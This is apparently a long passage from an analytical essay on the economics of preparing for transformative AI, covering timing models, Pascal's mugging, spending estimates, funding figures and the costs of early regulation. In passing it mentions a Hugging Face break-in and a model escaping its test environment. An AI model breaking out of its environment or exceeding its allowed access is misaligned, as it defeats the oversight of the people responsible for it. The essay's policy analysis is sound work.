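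The estimates were very rough, and some came from only five people, who had not discussed them. The lowest answer to each question gives a ratio of about 0.1, and the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt also tried an opposite model, in which work done today makes later work grow in proportion. In that model, preparing for a late arrival was 1.5 times as valuable as preparing for an early one. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models, and concluded only that people might be investing too little in preparing for an early arrival.

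He also explained why they might neglect it. Suppose someone rightly gives a 1% chance to AI arriving soon. If it doesn't, people will probably look back and think the chance was practically zero, and those who prepared will look silly. Few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably seem a waste of time afterwards.

The case for preparing now looks stronger than it did in 2015. The median ratio of 0.22 implies that if AI arrived within 70 years, there was about an 18% chance it would arrive by 2035. Metaculus and the AI Futures Project now put the chance of it arriving by 2035 above 50%.

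But early arrival deserves extra weight only while preparation for it is neglected. Ord now suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be doing too much to prepare for an early arrival and too little for a late one, while governments, universities and the rest of society do too little for an early one. The same model can therefore support both a ten-year project for a safety researcher and an emergency plan for a government.

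### Start now, or in five years?

An example with invented numbers shows how these reasons fit together. Suppose preparation takes five years, and people can start now or in five years. There is a 20% chance that human-level AI arrives before year 5, a 20% chance that it arrives between years 5 and 10, and a 60% chance that it arrives later.

If people start now, they finish by year 5, in time for 80% of the cases. If they wait, they finish by year 10, in time for 60%. But the later work is better aimed. Let e be the usefulness of early work as a fraction of the usefulness of later work. Starting now is better when

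0.8 × e > 0.6,

that is, when early work is more than 75% as useful as later work.

Ord's figures fall well below and well above this threshold. Specific research worth a tenth as much as later research is below it, since 0.8 × 0.1 is 0.08, while recruitment worth ten times as much is above it.

The threshold changes with the forecast.

| Before year 5 | Years 5 to 10 | Later | Early work must be at least this useful |
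|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 95% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

A higher chance of very early arrival does not always strengthen the case for starting a five-year programme now. In the last row, AI probably arrives before year 5, before either programme would be ready. The choice depends on how the remaining probability is split between years 5 to 10 and later. Someone who believes the last row should mostly look for preparations that take one year instead of five.

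The same formula works with real forecasts. In March, Ord broke down Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term: a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. Preparation finished by the end of this term would be in time in 72% of cases, compared with 37% if it finished a term later. On this forecast, early work needs to be only about 51% as useful as later work (0.37 ÷ 0.72) to have the same expected value.

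Cotton-Barratt's extra weight on early arrival also lowers the threshold. Suppose preparation is worth twice as much if AI arrives between years 5 and 10, because few other people will have prepared by then. Starting now is then better if early work is more than 60% as useful as later work, since (2 × 0.2 + 0.6) × 0.6 = 0.6.

Half-finished work may also be useful, but this makes little difference because it helps both programmes. If AI arrives halfway through a programme on average, and half the work has half the value, the threshold rises from 75% to 78% (0.7 ÷ 0.9). Waiting also saves the full cost of the work in the 20% of cases where AI arrives before the work would have begun. If the preparation costs a tenth of what it is worth, that saving alone raises the threshold from 75% to 77.5%.

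Ord applies the same kind of reasoning to his own career. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees about a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first. He used to think there was no time for another book, but on these figures the project keeps 80% of its expected value. This calculation compares writing the book with doing nothing. To decide between writing it now and later, he would also have to consider how much better a later book would be.

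### Did early alignment research pass the test?

Some researchers who worked on alignment before today's systems existed expected part of their work to lose its value. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, reproduces the summary of a project recommended for a grant of about $120,000. The project's researchers did not expect superintelligent systems to have the same architectures as the systems of the time.

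That was a reasonable expectation. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the leading general systems of 2019 were programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing huge numbers of games against itself. Within a few years the leading systems were language models, and Russell's work on switching machines off only partly applies to them.

Researchers in 2014 also could hardly have planned for some of the advantages that language models brought. Many of these models now write out their reasoning in words people can read, and Wiblin reports that Ord considers this an extraordinary and unexpected help to safety.

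The best evidence on the other side is the training method that Christiano helped invent. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one, and the system learned from their choices. Five years later, developers used the same idea to make language models follow instructions, so the safety researchers' method worked on a very different kind of AI.

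The method succeeded, but it also helped turn language models into popular products, which brought far more money into AI and probably brought the dangers closer. Companies also had a strong commercial reason to invent it, so someone with no interest in safety might have done so anyway. Ord said this is one way early work could lose its value.

Developers now also reward language models for high scores, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned. This has made some older work more relevant again. The break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of failure Russell and Wiener had warned about, but their warning didn't give OpenAI a way to prevent it.

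Nobody has measured the average value of this research. Suppose that one project in ten kept its full value and the others kept a tenth. The average would be 19%, far below the 75% in the example. If the one successful project was worth seven times as much as typical later research, the average would rise to 79%, enough to justify the early start. So the answer depends heavily on how much credit the 2017 method deserves. Because that method had commercial appeal and side effects, the technical research as a whole probably fell short of 75%.

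Recruiting and training seem to have done better. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field he called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what that meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them. Ord also meets people working on major risks who say his 2020 book *The Precipice* inspired them. He is choosing his examples from projects that worked, and other groups may have recruited people to no effect. But there is good reason to expect training to keep its value, since a researcher who started with game-playing programs can switch to language models even if a theorem about the old programs doesn't apply to them.

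Technical research that starts in 2026 is more likely to be useful than research that started in 2014, because the systems it studies may be similar to the first human-level AI. This is most likely if such AI comes soon. Ord points out that nine years is long enough for the core technology to change, since language models of today's kind did not exist nine years ago. In the example, suppose work begun now is 90% as useful as later work if AI arrives in years 5 to 10, but only 50% as useful if it arrives after that. Starting now then gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.48, which is less than the 0.6 from waiting. If preparation for the earlier period counts double, starting now gives 0.66 and is slightly better.

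People can also start now and, if AI has not arrived by year 5, start again with what they have learned. Without double counting, this gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.78, compared with 0.6 for waiting. The early programme is then worth having if it costs less than 18% of the value of well-aimed preparation, even if most of its results are out of date by the time they are needed.

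## Is this a Pascal's wager, and how much effort would the stakes justify?

The case for preparing early rests on multiplying an enormous loss by a probability that nobody can measure. Critics object that if a tiny probability of a vast loss were enough to justify action, anyone could claim the same resources by inventing a large enough threat.

### The wager and the mugger

The objection takes its name from the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist. A believer who is right gains eternal happiness, while one who is wrong loses only a few worldly pleasures. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it hardly matters how small the probability is. The classic reply is that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. The same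 reasoning would then support disbelief as strongly as belief.

Pascal's mugging, a story that Yudkowsky invented and Bostrom retold, uses a very large finite stake instead of an infinite one. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill a vast number of people. If you think the chance he is telling the truth is one in a quadrillion, he can threaten to kill a quintillion people, and the expected loss from refusing is then a thousand lives. Someone who always maximised expected value would have to pay him, and then pay the next stranger with the same story. Nearly everyone thinks this would be foolish, though philosophers disagree about why.

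Some arguments about existential risk do resemble Pascal's wager. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Bostrom put the expected loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10¹⁶ human lives, even if people never settle space or run minds on computers. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. By that reasoning, a donor should prefer a project with a one-in-100-million chance of saving humanity to one that is certain to save 50 million people, even though nobody could tell the first project from one with no chance at all.

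### The chance of disaster and the chance of preventing it

Defenders of AI safety work usually reply that the probabilities are not tiny. The median AI researcher in the latest survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. Superforecasters gave 0.38%, or about one in 260, but governments routinely pay to remove risks much smaller than even that.

There is also some evidence for the danger from AI, whereas the mugger offers none and picks his number to win the argument. Companies are trying to build human-level AI, and their systems have already done things nobody intended. The survey figures may be badly wrong. But to put AI in the same class as the mugger's threat, a critic would have to be confident that the chance of disaster is below something like one in a million, and it's hard to see what could justify that confidence.

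This reply works for the chance of disaster, but the chance that a given effort prevents the disaster may still be tiny. Suppose 10,000 researchers together lower the risk from 10% to 9%. On average, each has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the disaster. With eight billion people alive, that is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, but each researcher's work will almost certainly not affect whether the disaster happens.

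Voters are in a similar position, since one vote almost never decides a national election. Few people think this makes voting like paying the mugger, because millions of votes together do decide elections. Similarly, 10,000 researchers together might lower the risk by a percentage point, whereas paying a million muggers would still achieve nothing. A government choosing whether to fund the whole programme therefore doesn't face a Pascalian gamble, even if each researcher seems to.

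The comparison with voting is imperfect because safety work can backfire, whereas a vote for a candidate can't count against her. The training method that Christiano helped invent partly backfired when it brought more money into AI. If a project has a three-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster and a two-in-a-million chance of causing one, two-thirds of its apparent value disappears, and nobody can measure either probability. This is a milder form of the many-gods problem. It is a good reason to distrust precise claims about the value of a single project, and to prefer work with some visible effect on how AI systems behave.

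### Has the value of the future been exaggerated?

Thorstad (2023) objects to the large numbers for a different reason. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, which the journal *Ethics* published in 2024, argues that people who calculate the value of reducing existential risk make errors that inflate it, perhaps by enough to undermine the moral case for the work.

One mistake is to judge a project by cumulative risk, the chance that humanity dies out at any time in a very long future, when the project lowers the risk only in its own period. Lowering cumulative risk by a millionth of a percentage point is harder than it sounds. If every century is equally dangerous, the risk per century would have to stay below about two in a million for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years. A research programme that makes this century safer does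 not keep the risk that low for the ten million centuries after it.

Another mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger that remains after the project has succeeded. If every century carries a risk r of extinction, humanity can expect to last about 1/r centuries. Ending all the risk in this century then removes a chance r of losing 1/r centuries, so the gain is

r × (1 ÷ r) = 1 century.

Ending every existential risk for a century is worth the same whether r is 1% or 50%, because a higher r means more risk to remove but also a shorter future to protect. If ten billion people live in a typical century, the benefit is ten billion lives. This is still enormous, but it is a millionth of Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶.

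Finally, Thorstad objects that these estimates neglect population dynamics. Bostrom's figure corresponds to a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, but birth rates are falling in most countries. If each generation were three-quarters the size of the one before, all future generations together would be only three times as large as the present one.

The best reply is that the danger may be temporary. If humanity survives this century and the risk then falls to one in a million per century, it can expect to last a million centuries, and removing one percentage point of risk today adds 10,000 centuries to that expected future. This argument suits AI better than most dangers, because moving to superintelligence is largely a step risk, meaning one faced only during the transition, and a well-aligned superintelligence could help people deal with later threats. But the superintelligence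 would have to keep every other danger close to zero for an extremely long time.

The large numbers return even if this safe future is uncertain. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to a future with a 20% risk in every century, and a 10% chance to the safe future just described. The expected length of the future is then about 100,000 centuries, nearly all of it from the 10% chance. A 10% chance is not Pascalian, but someone could make the same calculation with a one-in-a-billion chance of an even longer future, and that would be the mugger's reasoning again.

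Thorstad's criticisms are therefore strong against anyone who relies on astronomical numbers but much weaker against anyone who doesn't, because the deaths of eight billion living people would be a catastrophe regardless of the risk in the year 3000 or the birth rate in 2100.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also want governments to set the long-run argument aside, though they favor spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think the argument "overshoots", because a government that followed it would place extreme burdens on its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would not accept this, so Shulman and Thornley base their case on what people will pay for their own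 safety.

### A hundred thousand dollars a person

Jones had already used such figures to ask whether to build a dangerous AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build it and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. The usual American figure is $10 million a life, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the country's yearly GDP of about $85,000 a person.

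That would be the value of removing the whole risk. To find out how much to spend when money removes only some of it, Jones derives a formula:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests that it is at least 0.01, which is a modest assumption. At that rate, spending a thousand times as much would lower a 1% risk only to about 0.93%. The value of life is $10 million divided by average yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180 years of consumption. The result is

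0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile, even if future generations count for nothing.

His full model assumes a single 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present population, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP a year.

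Because nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones varied them across ten million simulations, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. It was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, which happens when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. For example, Jones finds that people should spend nothing if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in his main case.

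Jones compares these sums with the response to Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP, mostly by limiting economic activity, for a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In proportion, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade. The comparison makes large sums seem less absurd, but people could see Covid patients dying and knew that staying at home would reduce infections. No known measure would work as directly against an AI takeover. Jones says the comparison has many limitations and that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

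### An error in the 15.8%?

Spending 15.8% also fails a simple cost-benefit check. Over ten years it comes to about $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life, so the spending costs about four times what it is worth.

The cause seems to be that the March 2025 draft counts ten years of benefits but only one year of costs. Its case for spending anything at all becomes stronger the more years there are before the disaster. But spending the same share of GDP for ten years instead of one removes more risk and also costs ten times as much, so the extra years shouldn't make the first dollar more worthwhile. The table gives the best yearly spending from the draft's equation and from the same equation with all ten years of costs included.

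| Risk with no spending | Draft's equation | With all ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | Nothing |
| 1% | 15.8% | Nothing |
| 2% | 23.2% | Nothing |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

When the full costs are counted, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. Jones's headline figure is then right at the 10% risk that the median AI researcher gives, provided the danger falls within ten years, although the survey question set no such limit. The figure is wrong at the 1% risk he assumed, and the simulations' average of 8.1% is too high for the same reason.

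The simpler calculation is more defensible, but it supports spending 1.8% of one year's GDP in total, not each year. For the United States, that is about $500 billion, or $50 billion a year for a decade.

### How much risk can money remove?

A 1% risk justifies spending $500 billion in the simple version and nothing in the full model. Both use the same value of life, so the difference comes from how much risk spending is assumed to remove. In the simple version, each doubling of spending removes the same share of the risk, so the first few billion dollars reduce it a great deal. In the full model, the first dollars are only slightly more effective than later ones, and spending a whole year's GDP, around $28 trillion, removes a quarter of a percentage point.

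Jones has evidence for the value of life from wages and safety rules, and surveys provide at least an informed opinion about the risk. His estimate of how much safety spending reduces that risk rests only on what seems plausible to him. Spending 1% of a year's GDP costs $850 a person and is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of death by more than about one in 12,000. In his full model, the first 1% lowers it by about one in 29,000, so it isn't worth the money. It would be well worth the money if safety research were ten times as effective, and no experiment has shown which level of effectiveness is closer to the truth.

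Gan's work implies much larger effects. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. In the model, this lowers a 75% risk of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% risk to 14%. Like Gan's figures for a pause, these rest on assumptions, not measurements, but they show that someone who expects a high risk and productive research should consider this a good use of computing power. The paper also warns that committing resources before knowing how well the safety technology works can be harmful if safety work also makes AI more capable.

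### A limited budget for several dangers

Shulman and Thornley ask how little a set of measures has to achieve to be justified, which avoids modelling how effective the measures would be. They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, they get a combined risk of about 1.85% per decade. An American alive today then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

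They propose spending less than $400 billion over a decade on measures including new vaccines, early detection of pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They claim that these would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

1. Anyone's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9, so each American's risk falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Among 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
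3. At $7 million a life, the lowest official figure, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

The benefits exceed the cost even on these cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. Using that figure, a higher value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

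This argument answers the Pascal objection better than any appeal to the distant future, because it limits how much a government should spend. On the cautious assumptions, the limit is $646 billion for a reduction of 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley say that a $1 trillion measure with the same effect would be too expensive for the United States alone, though a group of countries could sensibly share the cost. The possibility of trillions of future lives does not raise these limits, because the argument counts only the lives of citizens.

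The weak point is again how much the measures would achieve. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and they think it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The thought experiment clarifies their claim but provides no evidence for it.

AI is also a small part of the package, at up to $10 billion of about $320 billion in itemised costs. Most of the money is for pandemics, where the case is easier to make. A repeat of Covid-19 might cost America $16 trillion, so the pandemic measures could pay for themselves even if they never prevented a global catastrophe. The whole package could therefore be worthwhile even if the AI spending were not, so AI safety needs its own test. On the cautious assumptions, $10 billion for AI safety is worthwhile if it has more than about a one-in-65,000 chance of preventing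 a global catastrophe within the decade. Many experts put the danger at several per cent, so this threshold is low, but it is still far higher than the odds the mugger offers.

### What people spend now

Spending on AI safety has grown very quickly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Ord's estimate that people spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. The best recent figures for charitable funding are in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists amounts for 13 funders that add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Some of these amounts are guesses, and the totals count some money twice because funders also give to one another.

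More than half of the 2026 total comes from one organisation, Coefficient Giving. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

Spending inside AI companies is harder to establish. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in one week of July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Its computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of the year (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). If all of that had been for research, 6% would be about $540 million. Safety computing must have cost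 less, because much of the bill was for serving customers, but salaries would add to the total. Judging from staff numbers, Olson wrote in March that companies' investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside their spending on more powerful systems (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, 2026).

If other leading companies spend similar amounts, the world's total for 2026 is probably a few billion dollars. That is far below the $50 billion a year from Jones's simple calculation. Spending 1% of American GDP would take about 150 times what the charities on Manifund's list expect to give. But Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion over a decade is only $1 billion a year, and charities alone now exceed that. In 2020, someone could argue that AI safety was badly underfunded because almost nobody paid for it. In 2026 they need a new argument, about what the next billion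 dollars would achieve.

Money may not be limiting the work at present. Coefficient Giving says the main obstacle to doing more is its own staff time, and it sees more promising projects than people to work on them. Tens of billions of extra dollars next year would therefore buy much less safety than the same sum spread over a decade, which would give new researchers time to train. Computing power is easier to increase. Anthropic could double the 6% within weeks by taking computing power from its other research, although its safety researchers would still have to think of enough useful experiments.

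## What does it cost to act too early?

If safety research turns out to be useless, people lose the money and the researchers' time. A mistaken rule can do more damage, because it binds people who had no part in the mistake and may stay in force for years. The harm from acting too early therefore depends on what people do and how easily they can stop.

### Research on machines that nobody builds

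In 2017 MIRI began looking for a new way to build AI that would be easier to understand and align than ordinary machine learning. In late 2020 it reported that this work had largely failed. By then the leading companies were moving to large language models, which the research hardly addressed.

MIRI was spending less than $10 million a year, and nobody else had to change their plans when it failed. The greater loss was the other work a group of talented people could have done at a time when few others worked on AI safety. Early alignment research has a mixed record, but a project like this does little harm beyond the money it spends.

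### Rules that fix the wrong target

Governments wanted rules for the most dangerous AI models before anyone could measure how dangerous a model was, so several used the amount of computation in a model's training as a substitute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶.

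In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. The problem has probably grown since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. One of these lets a finished model use more computing power on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count.

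*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) contains the best defence of these thresholds. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. If a threshold only decides who must register a model with the government, setting it badly makes some companies fill in forms unnecessarily. If it decides who may release a model, the same mistake could keep a harmless product off the market.

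This defence applies to harmless models a threshold catches, but not to dangerous ones it misses. A regulator with a register of large models might wrongly assume that all other models are safe. Even so, an incomplete register gives the government more information than no register would.

Rules that target the danger itself would be better, but nobody yet knows how to measure it, so early rules tend to target things that are easy to count. Gan compares several proposed rules by what a regulator would have to observe. A regulator enforcing minimum shares of computing power for safety research has to check how a company uses its chips, while one enforcing a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe needs outside assessors to estimate that risk.

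Rules can also lock in categories that later make no sense. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives the example of laws that label a whole field, such as insurance or hiring, "high-risk". Within insurance, an AI might decide whether to pay a claim or only read the text on a scanned form, and the risk differs more between these tasks than between insurance and other fields. Narayanan and Kapoor don't conclude that governments should avoid regulation. After American regulators set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the number of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly. Lawmakers can also make rules easier to correct. The European Commission, for example, can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law.

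### Power in fewer hands

In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages. It opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software, and proposed that it should always be able to read private communications. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

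Narayanan and Kapoor warn in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that licences for powerful models would give officials lasting control over what people may research and publish. Restrictions would also leave the most advanced work to a few companies, and only their staff would have enough access to study its dangers. If most products relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Windows.

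The encryption case also supports acting early, because the government eventually lifted the restrictions and people then got the benefits. By contrast, nobody can recall an AI model once its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are on the internet. But governments do not always give new powers back. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of dynamite, which terrorists used widely and which helped bring about a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance.

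### Patients and poor countries

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain a source of vitamin A, which many children in poor countries lack. Scientists first produced it in 1999, but no country approved it for commercial growing until the Philippines did in 2021, and a court there revoked the permits in 2024. *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated that the delay had already led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over a decade.

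Regulation was only part of the reason, since breeders also struggled for years to produce varieties with good yields. Still, people who want early rules for AI can easily overlook this kind of loss. Most opponents of Golden Rice lived where children get enough vitamin A. The people who decide how fast AI should advance are likewise healthier and richer than most people who might benefit from it.

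So far, rules on the most advanced AI models have not been the reason poor countries benefit less from AI. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, even though the same systems exist everywhere. Slowing the next generation of models would not take away a tool a clinic in Kenya could use today, and cheaper internet access might help its patients more than a better model would. The loss from slowing down would be larger if the next generation could discover treatments that present systems cannot.

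### Attention to present harms

Critics often say that the debate about extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. For example, the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped these topics to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly because a United Nations panel was going to cover the broader risks.

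Public concern about catastrophic AI risks doesn't seem to crowd out concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms. This is fairly good evidence about the public, but it doesn't settle whether a parliament with time for one AI bill, or a regulator that can hire only ten specialists, would neglect present harms to work on catastrophic risks.

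Some measures address both current harms and the risks of more powerful AI, so regulators don't have to choose between them. If developers have to report serious incidents, a regulator can learn through the same procedure about a biased hiring system and a model that escaped its test environment. A ban on training more powerful models, by contrast, does nothing for job applicants rejected by a biased system already in use.

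### False alarms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. It released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. Many researchers thought this was a publicity stunt. In August two recent graduates built a copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI published the original in November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far.

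OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 for only nine months, and it ended the delay when the evidence did not support its fear of misuse. GPT-2 now looks harmless, and people still bring it up when a company calls a new model dangerous. But the kind of harm OpenAI predicted came with better systems. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI-generated content in scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, though nobody has good figures for how common it is.

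False alarms are also unavoidable for anyone who warns of unlikely events. Suppose researchers warn whenever the chance of serious harm reaches 10%, and they judge these chances perfectly. Nine in ten of their warnings will be false alarms, and there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the first five all will be. The public would reasonably begin to doubt them, even though they had made no mistake. Saying "one in ten" instead of "dangerous" would help, and so would lifting restrictions promptly, as OpenAI did.

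### What it is worth to wait

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to flood a wild valley for a dam. They found that waiting has value when a step cannot be undone and people will know more later. Economists call this option value, because waiting keeps the choice open. It exists even if no one dislikes risk.

The next table applies the idea to a hypothetical AI system used for ten years. It has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good a year and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm a year.

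| Choice | If the system is good | If it is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | +100 | −100 | 20 |
| Deploy now, and withdraw it after a year if it is harmful | +100 | −10 | 56 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, then decide | +90 | 0 | 54 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then deploy | +90 | −90 | 18 |
| Ban it for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deploying the system now has a positive expected value, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if nobody could withdraw the system, waiting a year would be worth 34 units more than deploying now. Waiting would still be better unless the delay lost more than two-thirds of the total benefit. If people could withdraw the system after a year, deploying it now would be better.

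The result does not always favour caution, because other steps besides deployment can be irreversible. In this example, a ban that no later government could lift would be worth nothing, 20 units less than deploying the system irreversibly. A patient who dies during the year of waiting can't benefit from what people learn that year. Waiting has no option value if nobody learns anything, which is why the fourth choice is slightly worse than the first.

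Most choices about AI have something irreversible on both sides, so irreversibility alone can't settle them. People also have to ask how much they would lose by being stuck and how much they are likely to learn before they are stuck. Option value matters most in decisions that could cause extinction, because extinction is an extreme case of being stuck. For a decision about AI in insurance offices, the loss from a mistake might be small enough to ignore.

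### How slowly should people adopt a risky technology?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), two economists at MIT, built the first detailed economic model of this question for AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some industries will be unable to go back to the old one. They give the use of ChatGPT in secondary schools as an example of something hard to reverse.

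In their worked example, the chance of a disaster is 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries that use the technology at that point are stuck with it. The damage in each industry is between one and five times what the technology produces there. Every quiet year is good news, so the estimated chance of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. An industry should switch once

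(gain this year) > (chance of disaster this year) × (chance of being stuck) × (loss if stuck).

The least vulnerable industries therefore adopt the new technology first, and adoption speeds up as people become more confident. Every industry should be using it after about 40 years if it improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old technology, and after almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

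There are two reasons to adopt a better technology more slowly. First, the harm grows with the technology's abilities, as better language models can produce better disinformation. Second, when a technology grows quickly, most of its value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. With a 4% discount rate, the first year's output is 1.4% of the technology's total discounted value at the slower growth rate and only 0.2% at the faster one. But by Acemoglu and Lensman's equation, the first industries should switch sooner when growth is faster, after about 9 years instead of 18, while the most vulnerable ones should wait much longer.

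If a disaster would do less damage than the technology does good, the result reverses, and faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology sooner. The 40 and 60 years also depend on the assumption that the new technology is no better than the old one at first, so early adopters gain almost nothing. If it started out 50% better, the wait in the slower case would fall from about 43 years to 29 under the same equation. The model can't handle the highest growth forecasts, because the technology has to grow more slowly than the 4% discount rate.

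The model's most doubtful assumption for AI is that people learn about the danger at the same speed however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman mention this themselves, and say that if people learn by using the technology, trying it in a few industries might be a good idea. The model also covers only the spread of a technology that already exists, so it leaves out accidents during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

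The case for some regulation is stronger than the case for the specific dates. A company that pays for only part of the damage it causes will adopt the technology too soon. Companies may also adopt it for the most harmful uses before safer ones, because the harmful uses can be very profitable. For example, an AI that spreads disinformation might do great harm to a democracy while making money for a social media platform. A tax at the same rate for everyone can delay adoption but can't change this order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve matters by letting low-risk industries adopt the technology freely and barring the most dangerous ones from using it until a set date.

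### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People learn about AI both by using it and by waiting. Tests may reveal a flaw before a system is in use, but some side effects appear only after millions of people have used it, and others only after years. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can't scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gain.

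They recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows so far. The company may not exceed that level but can go as slowly as it likes without penalty. When new evidence arrives, the regulator recalculates the limit.

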